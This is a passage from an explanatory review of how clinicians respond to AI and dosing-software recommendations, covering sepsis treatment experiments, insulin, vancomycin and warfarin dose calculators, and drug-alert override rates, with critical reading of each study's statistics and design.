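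Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), a group at Imperial College London that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, measured how much its recommendations changed the doses doctors chose. Their study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor worked through 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose an hourly dose of fluid and of vasopressor for each patient.

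For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw either the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients or the AI Clinician's recommended doses, with or without a simple explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen with each kind of added information to those chosen from the clinical data alone.

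| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| **Other doctors' doses** | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| **AI recommendation** | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| **AI recommendation with explanation** | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did. The table supports this only weakly, because the shifts are similar in size and each p-value compares doctors who had extra information with doctors who had none. Showing that AI advice is more persuasive would require comparing the AI and peer groups directly.

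The two kinds of advice also differed in form, since the AI gave one dose and the peer display showed a distribution of doses, which gives a doctor less reason to move to any particular number. Like the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, this comparison is not good evidence that doctors defer to a machine because it is a machine.

The figures count a shift in either direction as positive, so two groups of doctors would show some shift even if the extra information had no effect. The figures also don't measure whether the doses improved, because the study had no standard for the right dose.

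The advice made doctors' doses more alike only when it was lower than the doses they chose without it. When the advice was higher, doses became more varied. One possible reason is that some doctors followed high advice while others kept their doses the same, whereas low doses bunch together because nobody can give less than zero. A hospital that bought such a system to standardise treatment might therefore not get that result.

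Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely their doses matched its recommendations. More experienced doctors gave vasopressor doses very slightly closer to the AI's, but the relationship was so weak that experience would barely help predict what any one doctor would do.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

The same group then moved from a computer screen to a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each assessed six patients, for a total of 228 cases. For each patient, they chose doses for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation, and then confirmed or changed their choice.

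The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw six, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking, infected heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians had heard that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

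All 38 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, and 19 produced usable recordings. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, report that these 19 looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the eye) compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommended dose rather than the explanations beside it. The physicians did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin when the advice was unsafe. They may have compared the AI's dose with the one they had already chosen, without reassessing the patient's condition.

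Physicians changed their prescription after seeing the AI's recommendation in 105 of the 228 cases (46%). The researchers then asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes cases in which the physician asked for a second opinion without stopping the dose. Without those cases, the comparison is 83% with 29%.

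Counting a request for help as a success is also lenient. Many physicians would have asked anyway, since they wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, compared with 57% after unsafe advice. The colleague might also miss the danger, as senior physicians in this study failed to stop about one in six unsafe recommendations.

Physicians with less than five years of intensive care experience stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and more senior ones stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They differed more clearly in how often they asked for help, with juniors doing so 70% of the time and seniors 28%. If those requests are counted as stops, the figures rise to 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors should perhaps use some of these tools only when they can reach a senior colleague.

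In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, had decided to stop the unsafe dose but then agreed to let it go ahead. This happened in only 5% of these cases, but it shows that another team member can persuade a physician to reverse a correct decision.

Counting only the doses physicians stopped misses smaller changes to their own prescriptions. After unsafe advice, the average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The weight of advice, meaning how far physicians moved toward the recommended dose as a fraction of its distance from their first choice, did not differ significantly between the two. Unsafe doses were further from that first choice, so the same fraction produced a larger change. A physician could therefore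 refuse a dangerous dose and still prescribe something closer to it than before. However, the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

The researchers deliberately chose extreme doses, so subtler mistakes would probably be harder to catch. Specialists who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, but a safe dose is not necessarily the best one, so it is unclear how many of the safe recommendations physicians were wrong to stop. The task was also slightly unusual, because intensive care doctors often set a target blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the drug to reach it, instead of prescribing an exact hourly dose.

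### One recommendation, several options or a warning

Sivaraman and colleagues studied advice that was often imperfect but seldom absurd. They first broke down the model's results by type of patient, using records not used in training. The table gives the estimated value of the model's policy minus that of the doctors' actual treatment. Survival scored 15 points and death scored −15, with small adjustments for changes in the patient's condition.

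| Patients | Number | Model minus doctors (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **All patients** | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| **Severe organ failure** | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |
| **Abnormal results in at least five body systems or groups of tests** | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| **Many plausible treatments** | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| **Plausible treatments that varied widely** | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |

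The model did about as well for patients with severe organ failure as for everyone else. Besides the drop for patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, it did significantly worse for those with widespread abnormal results. Conflicting evidence about what to do seems to cause the worse performance, since a very sick patient can still have an obvious treatment.

The team therefore built its experiment from six complex cases. Each of the 228 American physicians worked through four to six of them, with no advice on one case chosen at random. For the rest, the researchers randomly assigned each physician one type of advice: a single recommendation, options to consider or options to avoid. The experts scored each plan from 1 to 7, and a choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient scored higher. Up to four plans could tie for the top score.

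| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| **One recommended treatment** | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| **Options to consider** | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| **Options to avoid** | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format led to significantly better or worse decisions than having no advice. The single recommendation had the largest advantage over no advice, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). Physicians who saw the single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, which supports choosing the first format over the second but is not evidence that using the software improves decisions.

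The evidence is weaker still in the preregistered analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point scores. There, the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the single recommendation's advantage over no advice was smaller. The single recommendation did significantly beat no advice in another analysis, which counted "good enough" plans and adjusted for the quality of the advice. But this was one of several alternative analyses, and the result would need confirming in a new experiment.

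Doctors did far better than the software alone (31.8%), both with its advice (56.3%) and without it (47.1%). The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that physicians did not follow the advice blindly. To show that the advice helped, the researchers would need a clear improvement on 47.1%.

Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and the increase did not differ significantly between good lists and poor ones. When the software wrongly warned against a good plan, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. These results are still surprising because researchers had expected that giving doctors several options, or only ruling out bad ones, would leave them freer to think and so protect them from poor advice. Several physicians found it confusing when the software suggested conflicting options, and 23 said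 they would rather be told what to do than what not to do.

### Advice adaptation

Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians did well with the single recommendation because they used it as a starting point and improved it. In their analysis, this "advice adaptation" means choosing a plan next to the recommended one on the treatment grid, keeping one part of the treatment the same and changing the other by one step. The table shows an invented case in which the software recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. A diuretic is a drug that makes the body shed fluid.

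| | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No vasopressor** | | Adjacent | Recommended | Adjacent |
| **One vasopressor** | | | Adjacent | |
| **Several vasopressors** | | | | |

The group had already seen clinicians treat advice this way in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, where "negotiating" meant something between accepting a recommendation and rejecting it. In the new experiment, physicians tended to accept the recommended fluid dose and change the vasopressor dose. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty about fluids, which is plausible given the trials. A doctor with no firm reason to prefer one volume of fluid over another has little reason to change the recommended one.

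Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good, so they did follow some poor advice. The change in how often they chose plans adjacent to the recommended one did depend on the quality of the advice. That share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% with good advice and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% with poor advice. The rise was not significant on its own (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was highly significant. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

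The researchers take this as a sign that physicians could tell good advice from bad. They think a surprising recommendation made physicians reassess the patient and then move partway towards it. Some physicians described doing so. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision" and spent more time thinking about the patient. Those who saw a single recommendation were also more likely to report second-guessing their plan.

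However, the evidence for this account is thin. Only seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the case, and five of those had seen the single recommendation. The Imperial studies, which used the same kind of decision, found little sign of extra thought. In the 2023 experiment, doctors spent about 80 seconds on each patient whether or not they had advice. In the simulation, unsafe advice did not lead physicians to look again at the patient's data. Neither finding rules out reassessment. A doctor can reconsider a case from memory, and a wildly unsafe dose may be easy to dismiss without much thought.

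A simpler explanation is that physicians moved towards the recommendation whether it was good or bad. When the advice was good, nearly half of unaided physicians had chosen an adjacent plan. If physicians moved one step closer, many of these would reach the recommended plan, and the share choosing an adjacent plan would fall. When the advice was poor, most unaided physicians had chosen something further away, so the same shift would bring many of them to an adjacent plan and that share would rise. Physicians who could not tell good advice from bad could therefore produce much the same pattern.

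On this explanation, physicians benefited because a better plan was often one step away when the recommendation was not optimal. The recommendation was optimal in only about a third of decisions. The experiment had only six cases, so this pattern may not be typical. If the software's errors had been larger, moving part of the way towards its advice could have made treatment worse, as it might have with the extreme doses in the Imperial simulation.

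The grid may account for some of the adaptation. Physicians could choose conditional plans, such as giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond, but the software could not recommend them. For the woman with the kidney infection, the share of physicians choosing a conditional vasopressor plan was 24 percentage points higher with the single recommendation than without advice. Some of those physicians may have broadly agreed with the software but added a precaution it could not express. When the experts rated only a conditional plan as best, the software could not recommend the best plan.

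The team decided to analyse adaptation after collecting the data, to explain the main result, so the finding is a hypothesis for another study to test. This experiment cannot separate the explanations because physicians did not record a plan before seeing the advice, so there is no way to tell which of them changed their plans or by how much.

A better test would record each physician's first choice, then show recommendations that differ from the experts' preferred plan by varying amounts. Another group would receive no recommendation, only a request to reconsider. If that group improved as much as the physicians who saw a recommendation, the benefit would come from reconsidering, and a hospital could get it without a model. If physicians improved only when the recommendation was close to the experts' plan, the model's accuracy would matter a great deal, even for doctors who seldom follow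 its advice exactly.

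## Insulin, warfarin and vancomycin: dose calculators in routine care

A blood test soon shows whether the last dose of insulin, warfarin or vancomycin was too high or too low, which is seldom so clear in sepsis treatment. Insulin lowers blood glucose, which a nurse can measure at the bedside. Warfarin slows clotting, and a clotting test shows by how much. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, and a laboratory can measure how much of it is in the blood. Doctors set a target range for each drug in advance, so a dose calculator can work out a correction and researchers can check whether patients reached the target. Most studies of these calculators involve real patients and real doses.

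### How software adjusts insulin

An insulin dose that suits a patient this month may be wrong next month. Hodish (2018), in *Insulin therapy for type 2 diabetes*, describes a woman whose dose needed 48 adjustments in 28 weeks. He estimates that a clinician doing nothing else could adjust doses weekly for only about 150 patients. Hodish co-founded a company that sells an automatic alternative, but the estimate is reasonable, since 150 patients at 15 minutes each would fill a working week.

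GlucoTab is an Austrian program that guides insulin treatment on hospital wards. It first calculates a total daily dose from the patient's age, weight and kidney function (Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues, 2026, *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*). Half is long-acting "basal" insulin and half is rapid-acting "bolus" insulin for meals. Each day the program recalculates the total from the last 24 hours of glucose readings, and a doctor confirms it. After each reading, usually four a day, the program also suggests a dose to the nurse, taking into account whether a meal is due.

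In a hypothetical example, such a program starts an 80-kilogram patient on 0.5 units of insulin per kilogram, or 40 units a day. If every glucose reading on the first day is above the target, it raises the daily dose by 10%, to 44 units. If any reading is below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), it cuts the dose by 20%, to 32 units. The cut is larger because high glucose usually causes harm slowly, whereas very low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can quickly cause seizures, coma or death. The program can adjust the dose without information about why the patient's needs have changed, and a poor starting dose matters less after each correction.

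In intensive care, patients usually receive insulin continuously through a vein, and their needs can change within hours. The LOGIC-Insulin software therefore responds to glucose readings and predicts how glucose will change. It accounts for feeding and steroid drugs, which affect glucose, so it can change the insulin rate before the next reading shows their effect. It also recommends when to take that reading.

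### How often nurses and doctors overruled the dose

*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reports the LOGIC-2 trial, which tested LOGIC-Insulin in 1,550 patients at two Belgian hospitals and one Dutch one. For one group of patients, nurses saw a recommended insulin rate and could confirm or overrule it. For the other, nurses chose the rate themselves.

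| | Software (777 patients) | Nurses alone (773 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| **Median share of time in the target range** | 67.0% | 47.1% |
| **Patients with severe hypoglycaemia (below 40 mg/dL)** | 7 | 9 |
| **Median daily insulin** | 32 units | 27 units |
| **Average time between glucose tests** | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| **Deaths within 90 days** | 91 | 89 |

Nurses followed more than 98% of about 21,000 recommendations. They made 240 small changes to the recommended rate and 147 changes of at least one unit per hour. The researchers considered only 14 of the larger changes justified, and nurses had made only two of those to avoid hypoglycaemia.

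Reviewing overrides can't reveal bad recommendations that nurses accepted. But if nurses had accepted many dangerously high doses, severe hypoglycaemia should have been more common in the software group, and it was not. It was so rare in both groups that the trial could have missed a modest increase.

The comparison group also provides evidence that the software changed treatment, which an acceptance rate alone can't show. Patients in the software group received more insulin and spent more time in the target range. Some of the improvement may have come from testing glucose about ten times a day instead of eight.

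The benefit depended on how well nurses managed without the software. It was smallest in Leuven, whose nursing practice the developers had built into the algorithm, and largest in Amsterdam. Amsterdam's nurses also made large changes to the software's recommendations most often, in 1.8% of cases compared with less than 1% at the other two hospitals. Override rates don't include periods when nurses did not use the software at all, as happened for more than eight hours with 80 of the 777 patients.

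Better glucose control did not reduce deaths, but the trial was not designed to test this. Doctors still disagree about how tightly to control glucose in intensive care, and an earlier large trial, NICE-SUGAR, found more deaths with tight control. A nurse may therefore be right that the software's dose will reach the glucose target, even if the hospital has chosen the wrong one.

Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, studied another system, Space GlucoseControl, in 40 patients in Graz and Zurich. Nurses overruled 59 of 3,285 recommended doses (1.8%), lowering 54 and raising five. Some thought the recommended change was too large, or too small to be worth making, and others felt uneasy about the dose. In one case, a nurse set 5 units per hour instead of 15.

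In a questionnaire about the system, 64% of the nurses who replied in Graz said they trusted it completely, compared with 11% in Zurich, yet the override rates did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that nurses can trust a system less without overriding it more, because few of the Zurich nurses replied and a dedicated study nurse ran the device there during the day.

In a study of 30 patients on an Austrian hospital ward, Aberer and colleagues found that nurses accepted 99.5% of GlucoTab's basal (background) insulin doses but only about 85% of its bolus (mealtime) doses. When nurses changed a bolus dose, they usually reduced it, typically by 2 units. One plausible reason is that they could see when a patient was unlikely to finish a meal, information the program lacked.

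Lichtenegger, Scholle-Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management*, studied the use of GlucoTab for nine people with type 2 diabetes, most of them elderly, receiving home care from Austrian Red Cross nurses. Physicians set the first basal dose themselves in eight of the nine cases, but nurses followed 295 of the program's 308 later adjustments to it (95.8%). All nine patients were already taking insulin, so the doctors had an existing dose to work from, and their setting the first dose themselves does not show that they distrusted the software.

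The share of glucose readings in the target range rose from 39.0% before the nurses used GlucoTab to 77.0% while they used it. It was still 70.8% in the six months after they stopped. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the nurses' training or from the simpler insulin regimen that most patients had switched to. With nine patients and no comparison group, the study can't separate these effects.

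### AI-assisted insulin dosing against senior doctors

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals to one of two groups for five days. In one group, a machine-learning system used each patient's records to recommend insulin doses for the next 24 hours, and physicians reviewed the recommendations on their morning rounds. In the other, endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience chose the doses.

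Patients in the AI group averaged 76.4% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points in favour of the AI (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI would count as non-inferior if the interval ruled out a disadvantage of 6 points or more, which it did. The trial did not show that the AI was better than the specialists. No patient in either group had a fingerprick reading below 40 mg/dL.

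Physicians adopted 752 of the AI's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the trial came close to testing the system on its own. The acceptance rate is weaker evidence of how doctors would behave in ordinary practice, because the protocol called for dosing based on the system's recommendations. Ying and colleagues also did not record the dose each physician would have chosen without advice.

The patients were in specialist wards mainly to get their diabetes under control. The researchers excluded people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and people having surgery. Endocrinologists chose the type of insulin regimen before the AI began adjusting doses. The trial did not test the system on general wards, where specialists are scarce and a hospital might most want it, or compare it with non-specialists.

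### Vancomycin: combining a population estimate with a blood level

Vancomycin treats serious bacterial infections. Too little may fail to cure the patient, and too much raises the risk of kidney injury. Doctors have traditionally adjusted the dose using the trough, which is the level in the blood just before the next dose. For infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA, American guidelines have since 2020 recommended aiming for a daily exposure of 400 to 600 milligram-hours per litre (mg·h/L). Exposure reflects both the concentration of the drug and how long it stays in the blood. Once levels have settled,

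daily exposure = daily dose / clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour, mainly through the kidneys. Before any blood test, software estimates it from a population model, a set of equations fitted to the drug levels of earlier patients. Suppose the model estimates 4 litres per hour for a patient of this weight, age and kidney function. A daily dose of 2,000 mg then gives an exposure of 500 mg·h/L, in the middle of the target range.

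Now suppose that a blood test shows a higher level than the model predicted. Taken alone, the result would imply a clearance of only 3 litres per hour. The software should not simply adopt that figure, because laboratory measurements vary and somebody may have recorded the wrong sampling time. A Bayesian method combines the two sources. In a simplified version for a steady infusion, the software chooses the clearance, CL, that makes this total as small as possible:

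(ln CL − ln 4)² / ω² + (ln CL − ln 3)² / σ²

The first part grows as the estimate moves away from the population figure, and the second as it moves away from the figure implied by the blood test. Here ω measures how much clearance varies between similar patients, and σ measures how unreliable a single blood level is. If ω is 0.30 and σ is 0.22, the best estimate is about 3.3 litres per hour. A less reliable blood test would leave the estimate closer to 4.

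With a clearance of 3.3, the original dose gives an exposure of about 606, just above the target range. Reducing the dose to 1,650 mg a day brings exposure back to 500. The compromise also limits the harm if one source is wrong. The new dose gives an exposure of about 413 if the population figure of 4 is correct, and 550 if the blood test is correct and clearance is 3. Both are within the target range.

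At the University Hospital of Würzburg, a clinical pharmacist runs software of this kind and sends the recommendation to the doctor. *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients* (Gundlach, Kunkel and colleagues, 2026) compared 57 patients treated this way with 216 earlier patients whose doctors had relied on trough levels. Kidney injury occurred in 14.0% of the newer group and 27.8% of the earlier one, but the earlier patients had more often received other drugs that can harm the kidneys. When the researchers matched similar patients, the difference was no longer statistically significant (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.9).

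About five days into treatment, 70.2% of the newer group were in the target range, compared with 55.1% of the earlier group. But the researchers judged the newer group by exposure and the earlier one by trough level. When they estimated exposure for the earlier group too, 41.7% were in range. This comparison is still biased towards the software, because the same program chose the doses and estimated whether they had worked. If its model got a patient's clearance wrong, the program could recommend the wrong dose and then report that exposure was in range. Glucose readings are a more independent test of insulin software, because they measure the outcome directly.

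The review *Model-Informed Precision Dosing of Antibiotics in Pediatric Patients* describes a simulation in 144 children, in which 70.8% would have reached the target trough with software and 37.5% with clinicians' judgement. The simulation has a similar weakness, because the researchers predicted these levels with a population model rather than measuring them in children given the recommended doses.

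The choice of population model also affects the advice. Gundlach and colleagues used different models for different patients and, for those with obesity, let the software compare how well two models fitted. *Improved Vancomycin Target Attainment Following a Quasi-Experimental Change in Pharmacokinetic Model* (Hughes, Tong and Hughes, 2025) covers patients at hospitals that switched the default model in one product after internal analyses suggested that another worked better. All three researchers worked for the product's vendor. After such a change, a doctor who had learned how far to trust the earlier advice might have to learn again.

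Following advice from Bayesian software could change many vancomycin dosing decisions. Alghamdi (2026), in *Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations*, compared clinicians' past decisions for 52 patients with what the software would have advised. The two agreed in only 26 cases. Clinicians had kept the dose the same for 29 patients, and the software would have recommended a reduction for 48.3% of them. The comparison does not show whether the clinicians or the software were right.

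Evidence from routine use is still limited. Alghamdi's review *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (2026) found only 15 studies, 11 of them on vancomycin. Most of the studies that assessed target exposure reported an improvement, but the review did not formally assess risk of bias. *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software* describes an international survey of 190 clinicians, mostly pharmacists. In the survey, 65% reported using Bayesian software in practice. The most common obstacle was the cost of a licence, which 65% mentioned.

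### Does following a warfarin algorithm improve control?

Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, but too much can cause serious bleeding. Doctors monitor it with the international normalised ratio (INR), which is higher when blood takes longer to clot. RE-LY, a large trial of blood thinners, gave doctors a simple algorithm that kept the dose the same if the INR was in range and changed the weekly dose by 10% to 15% if it was not. For a patient taking 35 mg a week whose INR was too low, that meant an increase to roughly 39 or 40 mg.

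*Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice* (2012) analysed 6,022 RE-LY patients at 912 centres in 44 countries. For every 10% increase in the share of a centre's doses that matched the dosing algorithm, patients spent 6.12% more time in the target range. The combined rate of stroke, clots elsewhere in the body and major bleeding was 8% lower, although the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.85 to 1.00) only just excluded an increase. The researchers could not verify whether doctors had used the algorithm, so a matching dose may have come from a doctor's own judgement.

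Part of the relationship may come from how the analysis counted matching doses. When a patient's INR was in range, leaving the dose unchanged counted as following the algorithm, but most doctors would have done that anyway. Clinics whose patients had stable INRs therefore appeared to follow the algorithm more closely.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. At two clinics, doctors leave the dose alone 90% of the time when the INR is in range and make the recommended change 50% of the time when it is not. The only difference is that clinic A's patients are in range at 75% of visits and clinic B's at 50%. The share of doses that match the algorithm is then

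clinic A: 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 80%

clinic B: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 70%

Clinic A has better control and appears to follow the algorithm more closely, even though its doctors behave the same way. A real clinic might also have steadier patients because it sees them more often or helps them take their tablets regularly. The researchers adjusted for characteristics of patients, centres and countries, but this can't fully remove a link built into the measure.

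A stronger analysis would include only visits with an INR out of range, and compare how often it returned to range after the recommended change and after other decisions. Even then, doctors might depart from the algorithm for a good reason, such as a new antibiotic that interacts with warfarin. Randomly assigning clinics to use either the algorithm or doctors' judgement would be more convincing.

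### When accepting nearly every dose is reasonable

For insulin, an acceptance rate of 98% may reflect appropriate reliance rather than automation bias, because evidence from LOGIC-2 suggests that the advice was usually good and that most large departures from it were unnecessary. A nurse who spent more time looking for reasons to disagree might have made treatment worse.

It helps that insulin software has a narrow task. It has to choose a dose that brings one measurement into a set range, and most of the information it needs is already in the chart. Sepsis software has to choose between fluids and vasopressors to prevent a death days or months later, so a doctor is more likely to have important information that the software lacks.

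Feedback also comes quickly enough for the next dose to correct the last one. In experiments with a fictional drug by Vinas and colleagues, physicians immediately saw whether each patient recovered but still misjudged the drug. With insulin, however, the software can adjust the next dose after a high or low reading, even if the nurse learns nothing from that reading about the software's accuracy.

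That protection depends on someone entering the reading. In the study by Amrein and colleagues, one patient had a glucose level of about 117 mg/dL, and Space GlucoseControl advised continuing insulin at 6.4 units per hour and testing again after four hours. The nurse felt uneasy and tested after 90 minutes. Glucose had fallen to about 81, but the nurse did not enter the result or change the insulin rate. At the scheduled test, glucose was 38, which is dangerously low.

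Amrein and colleagues mainly blame the long interval the software had recommended between tests, but they think the software would almost certainly have advised stopping the insulin if the nurse had entered the new reading. A count of overrides would miss this failure because the nurse had followed the recommended rate. The nurse had also done the extra check that people with automation bias are expected to skip.

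Limiting each dose change can reduce the damage from mistakes. RE-LY's warfarin algorithm changed the weekly dose by no more than 15%, so one bad recommendation was unlikely to be disastrous. Intensive care software must be able to make larger changes because a patient's insulin needs can change quickly. Nurses using Space GlucoseControl sometimes disagreed widely with the software, changing its recommended rate by as much as 18 units per hour.

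None of these insulin studies introduced wrong doses to see whether clinicians would notice. Their results support following the software on average, but they don't show that a nurse who accepts 98% of its recommendations would catch a dose calculated from another patient's weight. A nurse who checks every dose could have the same acceptance rate as one who confirms them without checking.

### Letting software change the dose within set limits

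If clinicians accept nearly every dose adjustment, they could instead approve the rules once and let the software apply them. UpDoc, a system for adults with type 2 diabetes, works this way. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the category "Calculator, Drug Dose" (FDA, 2025).

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes what the clinician, the patient and the insulin-dosing software each do. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose, and sets instructions for handling non-emergency high or low glucose. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by typing or speaking, or sends readings from a connected meter or sensor. The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings and tells the patient what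 to take.

For example, a doctor might prescribe 12 units of long-acting insulin a day, with increases of 2 units when morning glucose stays above the target and a maximum of 30. The software could raise the dose to 14 and then 16 without further approval from the doctor, but not above 30.

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes UpDoc as the first medical device software of its kind to use large language models that communicate directly with patients. A language model can give different answers to the same question, which would be dangerous in a dose calculation. The FDA's summary describes the dosing logic as deterministic, meaning that the same readings and settings always produce the same dose. The dose could still be wrong if the system recorded a spoken glucose reading incorrectly.

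The FDA cleared UpDoc on the basis of software testing, studies of whether people could use it safely, and its similarity to an earlier device called d-Nav. The agency's summary lists clinical studies of UpDoc as "not applicable". Hodish's company developed d-Nav, which usually adjusts insulin weekly but lowers the dose immediately after signs of hypoglycaemia. Ying and colleagues cite a trial in which health professionals using d-Nav achieved better glucose control than those working without it. That result may not carry over to UpDoc, because d-Nav's service, as Hodish describes it, also includes specialists who phone patients, correct mistakes and look for unusual patterns.

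The FDA has also authorised a plan that lets the company make certain changes to UpDoc later, including to the default glucose target, the number of readings in an average and the highest dose that a clinician can set. The company may also add features for mealtime doses. It must test each change, keep the dosing logic deterministic and notify users. A clinician who accepts the default settings could therefore be relying on the company's judgement about the limits as well as on its software's calculations.

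Under this arrangement, a clinician makes fewer decisions, but each affects more doses. A nurse who accepts one bad recommendation from GlucoTab may give the patient one wrong injection, but if a doctor enters 80 units instead of 30 as UpDoc's maximum, the wrong limit applies to every later adjustment until somebody notices. The mistake might do no harm for months if the patient needs little insulin, so good readings would not show that the doctor had entered the right limit.

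## Alerts and sound advice that clinicians ignore

Nurses and doctors accepted nearly every dose that insulin software recommended, but clinicians dismiss most of the drug-safety alerts that appear when they prescribe. Some of those alerts are right, and ignoring them is under-reliance. One cause is poor signals, because people stop reading alerts if most are false or trivial, and then miss the few that matter. Another is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to defer to software. More accurate alerts should help with the first cause, but clinicians with algorithm aversion may reject accurate advice too.

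### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 5% of the patients on a ward have a dangerous condition. An alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it appears for 80% of the patients who have the condition. Its specificity is 90%, so it stays silent for 90% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has the condition** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
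| **Does not have it** | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts are true, or about 30%. The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 19 patients without the condition for every patient with it. On a ward where only 1% of patients have the condition, the same software would produce eight true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its alerts would be true.

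Treating every patient who triggers an alert makes sense only if missing a real case does at least 2.4 times as much harm as treating someone unnecessarily (95 / 40). On the lower-risk ward, missing a case would have to do about 12 times as much harm. Missing sepsis might well be that harmful, but missing a mild drug interaction would not.

Checking a patient is less of a burden than treating one, but it still takes time. If each alert takes two minutes to check, doctors on the first ward would spend about seven minutes checking alerts for every real case they found. On the lower-risk ward they would spend 27 minutes, and a busy doctor there could reasonably decide that other patients need the time more.

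A high share of appropriate dismissals is weak evidence that doctors are finding the patients who need help. Suppose doctors on the first ward act on 15 alerts and dismiss 120. If they choose perfectly, all 15 patients have the condition, but the doctors still dismiss true alerts for 25 others. A reviewer would call the remaining 95 dismissals (79%) appropriate. If the doctors choose at random, they miss about 36 of the 40 patients with the condition, yet about 70% of their dismissals are appropriate.

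### Override rates and whether the overrides were right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. This share matters more for patients than the override rate, because overriding a useless alert does no harm.

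*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020), an earlier review of 23 studies, gives ranges for several kinds of alert.

| Alert about | Share overridden | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug allergy** | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| **Drug interaction** | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| **Dose** | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| **Kidney function** | 74–97% | 27–88% |
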